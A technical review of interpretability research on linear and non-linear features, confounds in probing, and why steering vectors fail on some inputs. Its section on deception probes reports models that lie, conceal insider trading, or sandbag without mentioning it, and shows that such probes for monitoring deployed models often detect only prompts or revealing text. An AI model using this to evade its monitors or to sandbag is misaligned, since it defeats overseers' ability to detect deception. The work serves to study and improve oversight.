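A feature is *multi-dimensional* if it needs a subspace (a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane) of two or more dimensions. It is *non-linear* in a stronger sense if no subspace isolates it from the other features, so that no linear edit can change it alone. Engels and colleagues accept this distinction. Their circle lies in a plane, so two linear probes can read its coordinates, and an intervention can replace them without changing the rest of the activation.

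Olah also asked what would make a circle a single feature rather than several one-dimensional features that occur together. Continuity would count as evidence, for example if the model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something close to this in Mistral, where the activations for "very early" on a given day were shifted towards the day before, and those for "very late" towards the day after.

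### Spirals and other curves

Numbers have both a size and repeating properties such as their last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models with six to eight billion weights encode the numbers from 0 to 99 as a spiral that combines the two:

h(a) ≈ a·u + Σ [cos(2πa/T)·p + sin(2πa/T)·q]

The sum runs over the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The vector *u* is fixed and represents the number's size, and each period has its own fixed vectors *p* and *q*. With T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share one position on a circle. With T = 2, all even numbers share one position and all odd numbers share another, so a single direction represents whether a number is odd.

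Circles are useful for addition because angles add. On the circle for last digits, 7 is seven tenths of a turn and 5 is five tenths. Adding them gives one full turn plus two tenths, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

To test the spiral, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on an addition problem and replaced the activation at the first number with the spiral's value for another number. Copying the real activation for the other number raised the model's score for the new correct answer by up to 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the spiral. An approximation that kept only the directions along which the activations vary most, using as many directions as the spiral has terms, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A spiral fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

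On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the spiral did worse than the directions of greatest variance. It seems to capture most of what GPT-J uses for addition but not everything the model encodes about numbers. The spiral is multi-dimensional but not non-linear in the stronger sense, because the whole curve fits in a subspace of at most nine dimensions.

Researchers have since found many more of these curves and curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. Lee and colleagues list a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B, and *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes curved encodings of probability distributions. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a theory of how these shapes might relate to meaning. In this theory, the angle between two activations can reflect the shortest path between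 them along the manifold.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width, which requires keeping track of how many characters the line already contains. A linear probe predicts that count with an R² of 0.985, but a single direction doesn't capture the whole representation. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance.

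Gurnee and colleagues replaced only the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count, and the model changed its prediction of whether the line would break. Removing those dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. A linear probe can therefore be nearly perfect even when the model encodes a feature in several dimensions.

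"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" argues that representing the number of characters in a line along a curve is a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own direction would use too many dimensions, while a single straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. The curve also helps the model compare the current count with the line width. Attention heads rotate the count and width curves relative to each other, so that the dot product of the two vectors is large when only a certain number of characters remain. If count and width each had only one direction, their dot product would grow with both numbers and would not indicate when they were close.

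Gurnee and colleagues also report that they first tried probing without looking at the model's learned features. This failed because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The Othello probes for black and white had failed for the same reason.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, has a partial remedy, which is to let the probe choose its own label. For a quantity *z*, such as the year in which a song came out, the method looks for a function *f* as well as the usual weights, and makes this as small as possible:

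average of (f(z) − w · h − b)²

A constant *f* would make the problem trivial, so *f* must have an average of zero and a variance of one. The method then finds further functions, each uncorrelated with the ones before it. Together, these functions describe the shape of the manifold.

Modell applied this to Llama 2 7B and 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The model encoded some functions of the date more precisely than the date itself, and the decades were roughly linearly separable. Adding vectors that follow the curve shifted the release year the model gave towards a chosen target. But the researcher still has to choose *z*. If *z* were the colour of an Othello piece, the method could never find ownership, because ownership isn't a function of colour alone.

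*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports similar steering for colours and temperatures. When the researchers moved activations gradually from one point on the curve to another, the model's descriptions changed smoothly. The paper places manifolds outside the linear representation hypothesis, while Modell considers them compatible with it. The two papers give largely the same account of what happens inside the models and differ mostly on whether a feature that needs several directions still counts as linear.

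### Magnitude in place of direction

A clearer exception comes from recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. The smallest networks gave each symbol one vector *e*, wherever it appeared in the sequence, and marked its place by size:

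h ≈ s₁e(first symbol) + s₂e(second symbol) + s₃e(third symbol) + …

Each scale *s* is much smaller than the one before, much like the place values of the digits in 725. The 7 is easy to read because it makes up most of the total, but reading the 2 requires subtracting 700 first. No fixed multiple of a three-digit number gives its middle digit. The network outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives it back as the next input and removes it, which leaves the next symbol with the largest scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

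They compared the onion version with two linear alternatives by trying to change symbols in the network's memory. For the linear versions, they searched for a subspace for each symbol in the sequence, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and replaced its contents. For the onion version, they subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one at the right scale. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the network then produced the intended sequence.

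| Numbers in the network's memory | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single symbols | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear, pairs of symbols | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The onion edit works on networks of every size, including the largest, where the linear edits work perfectly, so its success alone can't show that a network has an onion representation. The evidence for onion representations comes from the two smallest networks, where the onion edit works and both linear edits fail.

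A failed search might only mean that the search was poor. To check this, Csordás and colleagues ran the same search on equally small networks that never received their own outputs as input, and it found linear subspaces. They also trained ordinary non-linear probes to decode the whole sequence at once from the onion networks, and these failed too. Only probes that removed one symbol at a time could decode it.

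This is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, even when the hypothesis allows features to have several dimensions. It is unclear whether this matters for language models. The networks were tiny, repeating a sequence in order suits onion representations unusually well, and the larger networks had room for linear subspaces and used them. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, because transformers also have to fit many features into limited space, but the researchers didn't test this.

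### Is everything linear in a better basis?

The Othello result suggests that other features that seem non-linear may be linear under a different description, but it can be unclear which description is right. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the gravity between two objects and has a neuron that holds the square of their distance. The neuron could be described equally well as a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

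If we can add any coordinate, the reply is always true and therefore uninformative. Adding the product o × t makes colour linear, and adding a coordinate that contains the right answer would make any feature linear. The reply becomes testable when someone specifies a replacement feature and claims that the model's existing activations encode it linearly. A linear probe should then be able to read that feature on new data, and changing the feature should change the output as predicted.

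The Othello reply passed both tests. According to Nanda, Olah had predicted that the non-linear probes were computing colour from a simpler linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on the original study, expected the representation itself to be non-linear. For days of the week, the replacement is a pair of coordinates, and swapping those coordinates also worked. For the small recurrent networks, a defender would have to find linear subspaces that the search missed, and nobody has done so in these experiments.

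In all these cases, researchers had to work out the encoding. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, built a model in which the form of each feature is known. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* provides a small network that detects eight yes-or-no properties of short texts, such as whether a text mentions food. After one particular layer, seven of the properties each have their own direction, and the eighth has some other form. The task is to find the eighth and explain how the network encodes it.

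The hidden feature is whether the text mentions a country. Linear probes for the other seven reach an AUROC above 0.99, but the one for countries scores 0.49, while a small neural network reaches 0.99. Most of the information about countries lies along the direction for food, roughly like this:

| Text mentions | Position along the food direction |
|---|---|
| neither | −3 |
| a country only | −1 |
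| a country and food | +1 |
| food only | +3 |

The sign shows whether the text mentions food, and the distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country. No threshold can separate the middle two rows from the outer two, but the squared position alone predicts whether the text mentions a country with an AUROC of 0.98. The kind of relabelling that worked for Othello fails here because no combination of two of the other seven labels using "and", "or" or exclusive-or matches the country label more than about 51% of the time.

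The country feature is non-linear only at some layers. The network's last step is a weighted sum for each property, so the later layers must have converted distance from zero into a form that a weighted sum can use. Any claim that a feature is linear or non-linear therefore has to specify the layer.

The puzzle shows that a trained network can use a feature that a linear probe can't detect, but not how common such features are in language models, because BlueDot put this one there on purpose. The puzzle's solvers also knew that the information had to be present at every layer along the way, because the network detects countries with about 96% accuracy. If a language model's answers don't reveal whether it tracks a property, a linear probe that scores at chance could mean that the model doesn't encode the property or that it encodes it in another form.

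## What held-out and stratified tests of a probe show

A probe can score well on new examples by relying on a confound that is also present in the training data, so the value of a test depends on how its examples differ from the training examples.

### Five ways to hold out data

The simplest method is a random split, with perhaps 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing. In cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into, say, five parts, or folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. In label-stratified cross-validation, every fold has the same proportion of each class as the whole dataset. The remaining tests hold out something larger than a single example.

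| Test | What a high score rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | The probe only memorised labels for individual training examples | Near-copies of test examples in the training data, or any cue that goes with the label throughout the dataset |
| Label-stratified cross-validation | The same, and also one lucky split or a fold with lopsided classes | The same |
| Grouping by question | The probe recognised particular questions | A cue that different questions share, such as the wording around them |
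| Held-out template | The probe relied on the wording or layout of the training prompts | A cue that all the templates share, such as the source of the questions |
| Held-out dataset | The probe relied on the peculiarities of one dataset | A cue that both datasets share |

When a dataset contains several versions of each question, a random split could let a probe do well by recognising questions from its training data. Suppose there are 100 questions, each in ten paraphrases with the same label. After a random 80/20 split, almost every test item has a paraphrase in the training data. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all ten paraphrases of a question on the same side.

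Even with both label stratification and grouping, a test can leave an obvious confound in place. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. The usual test set contains 400 prompts labeled "testing" or "deployment". Noël trained a classifier only on the words in each prompt, using stratified and grouped five-fold cross-validation. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.993. Grouping made little difference (the AUROC was 0.994 without it) because only five prompts were repeats. The "testing" prompts were multiple-choice questions full of words like "choices", while the "deployment" prompts were real requests with words like "write". A probe that detects this difference in format will do well in every fold.

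Holding out a topic doesn't help if the prompt templates stay the same. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained probes to tell a small Qwen model's lies from its honest answers, using twelve facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on both others. But every lie followed a prompt proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the template, and proposes training on one format for eliciting lies and testing on another.

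Noël's main experiment shows how much the template can matter. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then computed a difference-of-means direction for each of the 36 pairs of wordings, using the same tasks throughout. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means that they point the same way. Directions from different pairs of wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task was enough to recover a pair's direction almost exactly, so testing on hundreds more tasks would reveal little about how the probe handles a new wording.

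The wording determined whether larger models seemed more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and probe score was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Two published studies had reported opposite signs for this correlation, and both results fall within the range that Noël's 36 pairs produced. Four models are few for a correlation, but Noël found that the trend for a given pair was similar on separate halves of the test set, and that both signs also appeared in two other model families.

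### Scores within each stratum

Stratified cross-validation usually keeps the proportion of each label class the same in every fold. This makes the score less noisy but does not control for other differences between the classes. To test for a confound, a researcher has to divide the test examples by the suspected confound and report the score for each group.

A probe might detect only a surface cue, such as a question mark. In a dataset of 1,000 items, half of them positive, this cue might appear in 450 of the positive items and 50 of the negative ones. It would then agree with the label on 900 items.

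| Test items | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| Cue disagrees with the label | 100 | 0 | 0% |

This probe scores about 90% on any random split and in label-stratified cross-validation. Balancing the folds by the cue as well would only give each fold its share of the 100 exceptions, so the probe would score exactly 90% every time. A probe that reads the property itself but makes random errors on a tenth of the items would also score about 90% overall. The two probes differ only in their scores within each stratum, where the second scores about 90% in both.

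The researcher also has to choose the right strata. Dividing the items by whether the cue is present gives two groups of 500, and the cue-reading probe is 90% accurate in each, because 90% of the items with the cue are positive and 90% of those without it are negative. The probe's reliance on the cue shows up in AUROC but not in accuracy. The probe gives every item in a group the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 within each group, compared with 0.9 on the whole dataset.

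A test set of 200 items would contain only about 20 of the exceptions, too few for a precise estimate. Cross-validation helps because it yields a held-out prediction for each of the 100. But stratified testing works only for confounds that somebody has thought of, and it needs some exceptions. If the cue agreed with the label on all 1,000 items, the most important group, the exceptions, would be empty.

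### When the dataset and the label are the same variable

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether the language model Qwen3-14B has distinct representations for three types of reasoning. Deduction applies rules to reach a conclusion that must follow, induction generalises from observed patterns, and abduction looks for the best explanation of some evidence. For each type they took 250 questions from a different benchmark: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. The benchmark a question came from therefore always identified its reasoning type. They deliberately copied this design from other studies of reasoning, which often use a separate benchmark for each type.

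They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and trained a linear probe at every layer. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate in label-stratified five-fold cross-validation. In a test with 5,000 random shuffles of the labels, the probability of getting such a result by chance was below 1 in 5,000. The three sets of activations also formed clearly separate clusters. Many researchers would take this as evidence that the model represents the three types of reasoning differently.

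Sahoo and colleagues then looked for other explanations. A probe for the source benchmark was also 100% accurate, which was inevitable because "deductive" and "from LogiQA" label exactly the same questions. αNLI offers two answer options and the other benchmarks offer four, but option count can't be the only cue, because a probe could still separate LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, which is chance, yet they take this as a sign that option count is an exploitable cue. A classifier that recognised the two-option questions and guessed on the rest would score about 67%.

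In the paper's central test, Sahoo and colleagues used a regularised linear regression to predict each activation from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, and they concluded that format entirely explains the original separation.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the probe would have fallen to chance even if the model represented reasoning type perfectly. Imagine that one number in the activation is 1 for deductive questions and 0 for all others. The regression can predict this number exactly from the source, since every LogiQA question is deductive and no other question is. It then subtracts the number along with everything else that distinguishes the benchmarks. In effect, regressing out the source leaves

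r = h − (average h for that benchmark)

The average of *r* is zero for every benchmark, and therefore also for every type of reasoning. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that a linear probe can achieve a lower training loss than the best probe that ignores the activations if and only if the classes have different averages. Including option count and response length in the regression doesn't change the argument, and the regularisation leaves at most a small trace of the label. Accuracy should therefore be near 33.3% whatever the model represents.

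The theorem also covers only linear probes. Sahoo and colleagues estimated that the activations for the three benchmarks spread over about 21, 28 and 34 dimensions. A non-linear probe might still use such a difference in dimensions after the averages are equal.

The study's design can't distinguish reasoning type from dataset, so neither the original 100% nor the later 33.5% is evidence of whether the model represents reasoning type. Sahoo and colleagues concede in their limitations that removing the source may remove genuine signal. They suggest removing only option count and response length, which would be a fairer test, but vocabulary and subject matter would still identify the benchmark.

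They offer two other kinds of evidence. For the first, they measured how similar the model's activations for each written solution were to its activations for a short handwritten description of each type of reasoning. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, and they infer that the model uses largely the same strategy for everything. With hundreds of questions, a gap of nine points is unlikely to be luck, though the subject matter of the benchmarks could have produced it. The measure is also crude, because it compares a whole solution with a short description.

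The second is a steering test. Sahoo and colleagues took the difference of means between two reasoning types and added it at layer 32 while the model retried at most 15 questions that it had previously got wrong. The model now answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% when they added random directions of the same length. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives

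p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

Without the random directions as a control, an improvement from 0% to 40% would look like a success. But the experiment is too small to rule out a real effect. With 15 questions, the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one extra correct answer. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, so the targeted direction would have had to beat all of them to pass the usual 0.05 threshold. The steering vector is the difference between two benchmarks, so it has the same confound as the probe, and even a large effect wouldn't have shown that the model uses a representation of reasoning type.

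### Crossing the label with the format

A crossed design could separate the two explanations by presenting every type of reasoning in every format. A researcher could take 100 short scenarios and write a deductive, an inductive and an abductive question about each. Each question would appear in four-option, two-option and open-ended formats. All three types would share the same source, topics and layouts, so a probe that used only these features would score 33.3%. Regressing out the format would now leave any differences between reasoning types intact, because format and type would be uncorrelated.

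The researcher should also hold out a format, for example by training on the multiple-choice questions and testing on the open ones. Some confounding would remain, because abductive questions ask for explanations and tend to use words like "why". A classifier trained on the text alone would show how well such wording identifies abductive questions.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tried a smaller version of this with evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Earlier probes had learned to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, which differed in both purpose and format. Devbunova added the two missing combinations. For tests in a conversational format, she used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue comprehension dataset. For ordinary requests in a benchmark format, another language model rewrote users' messages as multiple-choice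 questions or structured word problems. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Probe trained on the two usual groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Tests in conversational format | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests in conversational format | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

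The first probe behaves almost exactly like the cue-reading probe in the 1,000-item example. It is nearly always right when format agrees with purpose and nearly always wrong when it doesn't. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely affected it, so it was responding to the layout, not the tone.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept. This is less certain, because the design varies format independently of purpose, but source still varies with purpose. All the user requests, including the rewritten ones, come from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and none of the tests do. The second probe was also evaluated on items from the same four groups it was trained on. It may have learned to recognise typical ShareGPT content, and only tests and requests from new sources could rule this out.

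### Deception probes on new data

Confounds matter a great deal for deception probes. Researchers hope to use these probes to monitor deployed models, where they will have to work on conversations very different from their training data.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 306 true facts. Each fact appeared twice, once after a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive. They removed the last five words of each fact, so that the assistant could still have finished it with the truth or a lie, and trained the probes only on activations from the remaining words.

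On held-out facts, three of the five probes had an AUROC of 1.000. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on a new dataset called AI Liar, but the best score on another, Roleplaying, was 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that this gap comes from how the datasets define deception. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the system prompt differs, whereas in Roleplaying the system prompt is the same and the answers differ. The probes never received activations from the system prompt, but later activations can carry information from it, so the probes may have learned to detect a prompt that calls for deception instead of the deception itself.

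The size of the model may also matter. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a similar probe on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and that probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying. The two explanations are compatible, because a larger model might represent deception more clearly, and a probe trained on it might then rely less on the prompt.

A more direct problem is that probes can rely on text that reveals the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. In some of these tests, the system prompt or the model's written reasoning reveals the behaviour. Filtering out the revealing tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

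The same study also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On these models, the sandbagging probe's AUROC fell from 0.89 in the unfiltered tests to 0.51, and the bias probe's fell from 0.74 to 0.58. The models differed as well as the text, so the missing text may not explain the whole drop. But an AUROC of 0.51 is barely better than chance, and a probe that works only when the model mentions its behaviour adds little to reading the transcript.

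Even success on a new dataset can depend on vocabulary it shares with the training data. *The Illusion of Intent* examines probes for malicious requests that had scored almost perfectly across datasets. Removing the most predictive words reduced their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which is much worse than guessing. The probes could still detect a difference between malicious and harmless requests, but they now usually ranked the malicious ones lower.

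*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its probes for harmful requests clearly beat a keyword baseline on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. But much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper also found that a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't work on another. AUROC doesn't measure this failure because it depends only on how a probe ranks the examples, but anyone who uses a probe as an alarm has to choose a threshold.

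### Reversing the suspected cue

A researcher can also build a test set in which the suspected cue always points to the wrong answer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this for several confounds at once. They had Llama 3.3 70B and two other models answer factual questions twice, first as a normal assistant and then as someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the normal assistant's answer.

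In the first test, each answer comes after the prompt that produced it, so a probe could identify the false answers from the prompt alone. In the second, both answers come after the role-play prompt. A third test reverses the usual link between truth and obeying instructions. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, above "[11]", which is false but obeys it. The table gives the AUROC on Llama for four earlier types of probe and a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

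| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same role-play prompt | Instructions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

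The four earlier probes score about equally well in the first column. In the second, two of them fail, both trained on data in which the system prompt predicted the label. The other two still do well with the same role-play prompt but fail almost completely in the third column. A probe's sensitivity to a formatting rule evidently doesn't predict how it will handle role-play, even though the true answer goes against the prompt in both tests.

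The new probe's training data included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so true answers were no longer always the obedient ones. Its perfect score in the third column is therefore unsurprising, and its 0.976 on role-play is better evidence that the training helped. Other confounds probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the reversed-instruction test and on two similar tests for other confounds, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of an unidentified confound.

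### Repairing transfer by choosing components

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the information may be missing from the activations, or the probe may have learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found evidence for the second explanation. They trained a probe on Roleplaying, again with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested it on three other deception datasets. In one, the model may conceal insider trading in a report, in another it may deny the trading when asked, and in the third it may sandbag.

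They then described the activations by their principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. A probe trained on the new datasets did well using only the first 100 components from Roleplaying, with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.95. These components therefore contained the information, but the probe trained on Roleplaying weighted them in a way that didn't transfer to the new datasets.

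Yoo and Skapars tested how well a probe trained on Roleplaying could do on each new dataset by searching for the components that helped most there, while still fitting the probe's weights on Roleplaying alone. Eight to 15 components were enough for it to perform nearly as well as a probe trained on the new data. The search needs labels from the new dataset, so it gives an upper bound rather than a usable method.

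Yoo and Skapars's practical method replaces those labels with a language model's ratings. For each component, they gave the model the eight Roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the difference and rated how likely it was to apply to other kinds of deception. They kept the 19 components with the best ratings and trained a new probe on them.

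| Components | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the insider-trading report, the method raised the score from the original probe's 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the upper bound of 0.929. For sandbagging, it closed only 25% of the gap. On the remaining dataset, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

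The upper bound shows that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks a useful shared representation. But it doesn't prove that the model has a single representation of deception, because the search could pick the components that worked best on each dataset. Poor transfer can also come from the labels, which may group different behaviors together as deception. Lying in character and deliberately failing a test may be different things, in which case a good probe for one wouldn't necessarily detect the other.

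### Why passing every test doesn't show use

If a probe passes all these tests, on new questions, templates and datasets and in every stratum, the property is decodable across a wide range of text, but the model may still not use it. In an extreme case, a researcher could add a number to the activations that records the property but that no later computation uses. A probe would read this number perfectly on every test, and deleting it would leave every output unchanged.

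*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had picked the wrong one of several candidate answers. A linear probe on the final layer still identified the right answer in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the rate expected by chance. Information about the right answer had therefore reached the final layer without determining the output. Because the analysis covers only the model's errors, it does not show whether the model uses this information when it answers correctly.

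*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features that a probe relies on with the features that affect the model's answer. It used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the model's activations as the model judged statements true or false. It ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly a small change in them would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Many features with a large weight in the probe seemed to have little to do with the model's choice, although a smaller group influenced both the probe and the choice.

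If deleting a probe's direction changes the model's output, that doesn't show which feature the model had been using. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a trained probe gives some weight to features other than the intended one, even under the most favourable conditions. Deleting its direction can therefore remove those features too, and the loss of any of them could have changed the output.

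## Why a steering vector works on some inputs and fails on others

A steering vector can push a model towards a behaviour on some prompts and away from it on others. In the best-studied setup, it has the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of prompts. One explanation is that many behaviours have no fixed direction in the model's activations, but poor training data or overlapping concepts could cause the same failures.

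### How contrastive activation addition works

Most of the evidence concerns contrastive activation addition, a method that Panickssery and colleagues introduced. An earlier method subtracted a single activation for "Hate" from one for "Love", while contrastive activation addition averages over hundreds of such pairs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with 32 layers. The recipe has five steps:

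1. Write two copies of a multiple-choice prompt that differ only in the answer letter at the end. To study a preference for immediate rewards, the question might offer $10 now or $100 after a week. One copy ends with the letter for $10 and the other with the letter for $100.
2. Run the model on both copies and look at the position of that last letter.
3. Record the activation there at one chosen layer, in this case layer 13.
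4. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over 250 questions. The result is the steering vector.
5. Multiply the vector by a strength, usually 1, and add it at layer 13 while the model answers new questions.

The new prompts stop just before the answer letter. The vector therefore comes from a point where the prompt already contains an answer, but it is applied at a point where the model has not yet given one. The method assumes that the same direction works at both points.

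### The effect on a single input

To measure the effect on one prompt, Braun compares the model's scores for the two answer letters:

m = score(answer that shows the behaviour) − score(other answer)

effect = m with steering − m without steering

Here *m* is the logarithm of the odds of the answer that shows the behaviour against the other answer. Suppose the model assigns the first answer a probability of 12%, so *m* is about −2. A steering effect of +1.3 raises that probability to 33%. The other answer is still more likely, but the vector has shifted the odds in the right direction.

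An input is *anti-steerable* if the vector's effect on it is negative, and the share of such inputs measures how unreliable the vector is. The average effect can't show this share, because an average of +1.3 could come from +1.3 on every input, or from +3 on two thirds of them and −2.1 on the rest.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the effect of a steering vector varied greatly between inputs, and that on a substantial share of them it moved the model away from the intended behaviour. According to Braun, they tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, and behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other. They also traced part of the variation to the answer tokens, because a vector could make the model favour "A" over "B", or "Yes" over "No", whatever the question.

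### When the training pairs disagree

Braun looked for an explanation in the activation differences that go into the average. If they point in different directions, no single vector can match them all. Two small examples show what can happen:

| Differences from two training pairs | Steering vector (their average) | Cosine similarity to each difference |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.71 and 0.71 |
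| (2, 0) and (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 and −1 |

In the first row, the vector partly suits both inputs. In the second, it points in exactly the wrong direction for the second input, even though that input helped produce it.

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the differences and the steering vector. Braun measured it on 36 datasets of 1,000 two-choice questions each, covering behaviours from an interest in music to a willingness to manipulate people. The results below come from a shorter version of this work, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), which used 500 test questions per dataset.

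| Datasets | Directional agreement | Average effect | Anti-steerable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | 0.48 | 2.74 | 17.5% |
| All 36 | 0.33 | 1.30 | 33.2% |
| Six least steerable | 0.19 | 0.29 | 48.3% |

Across the 36 datasets, higher directional agreement went with a larger average effect (rank correlation 0.76) and a smaller share of anti-steerable inputs (−0.78). On the least steerable datasets, the vector moved inputs in the intended direction only slightly more often than chance.

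The correlation with the average effect is partly a product of the recipe. If all the differences have the same length, then

directional agreement = length of the steering vector / length of one difference

An agreement of 0.48 therefore means the vector is about half as long as a typical difference, and an agreement of 0.19 means it is about a fifth as long. Braun measured these lengths and found roughly this pattern. Adding every vector at strength 1 gives the least steerable behaviours a weaker push, which alone would shrink the effect. But a weaker push wouldn't reverse the effect, so the correlation with anti-steerable inputs is better evidence that disagreement matters.

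### Separation along the steering direction

Braun's other predictor is how well the steering direction separates the two sets of training activations. Each activation gets a position along the line through the two averages, and the discriminability index compares the gap between the averages with the spread around them:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

The two sets hardly overlap for accepting neutral changes to one's goals, one of the most steerable behaviours, but they overlap heavily for belief in average utilitarianism, one of the least steerable. Braun found that d′ correlated significantly with the average effect and with the share of anti-steerable inputs. These correlations are not independent confirmation, because d′ also correlated with directional agreement at 0.71.

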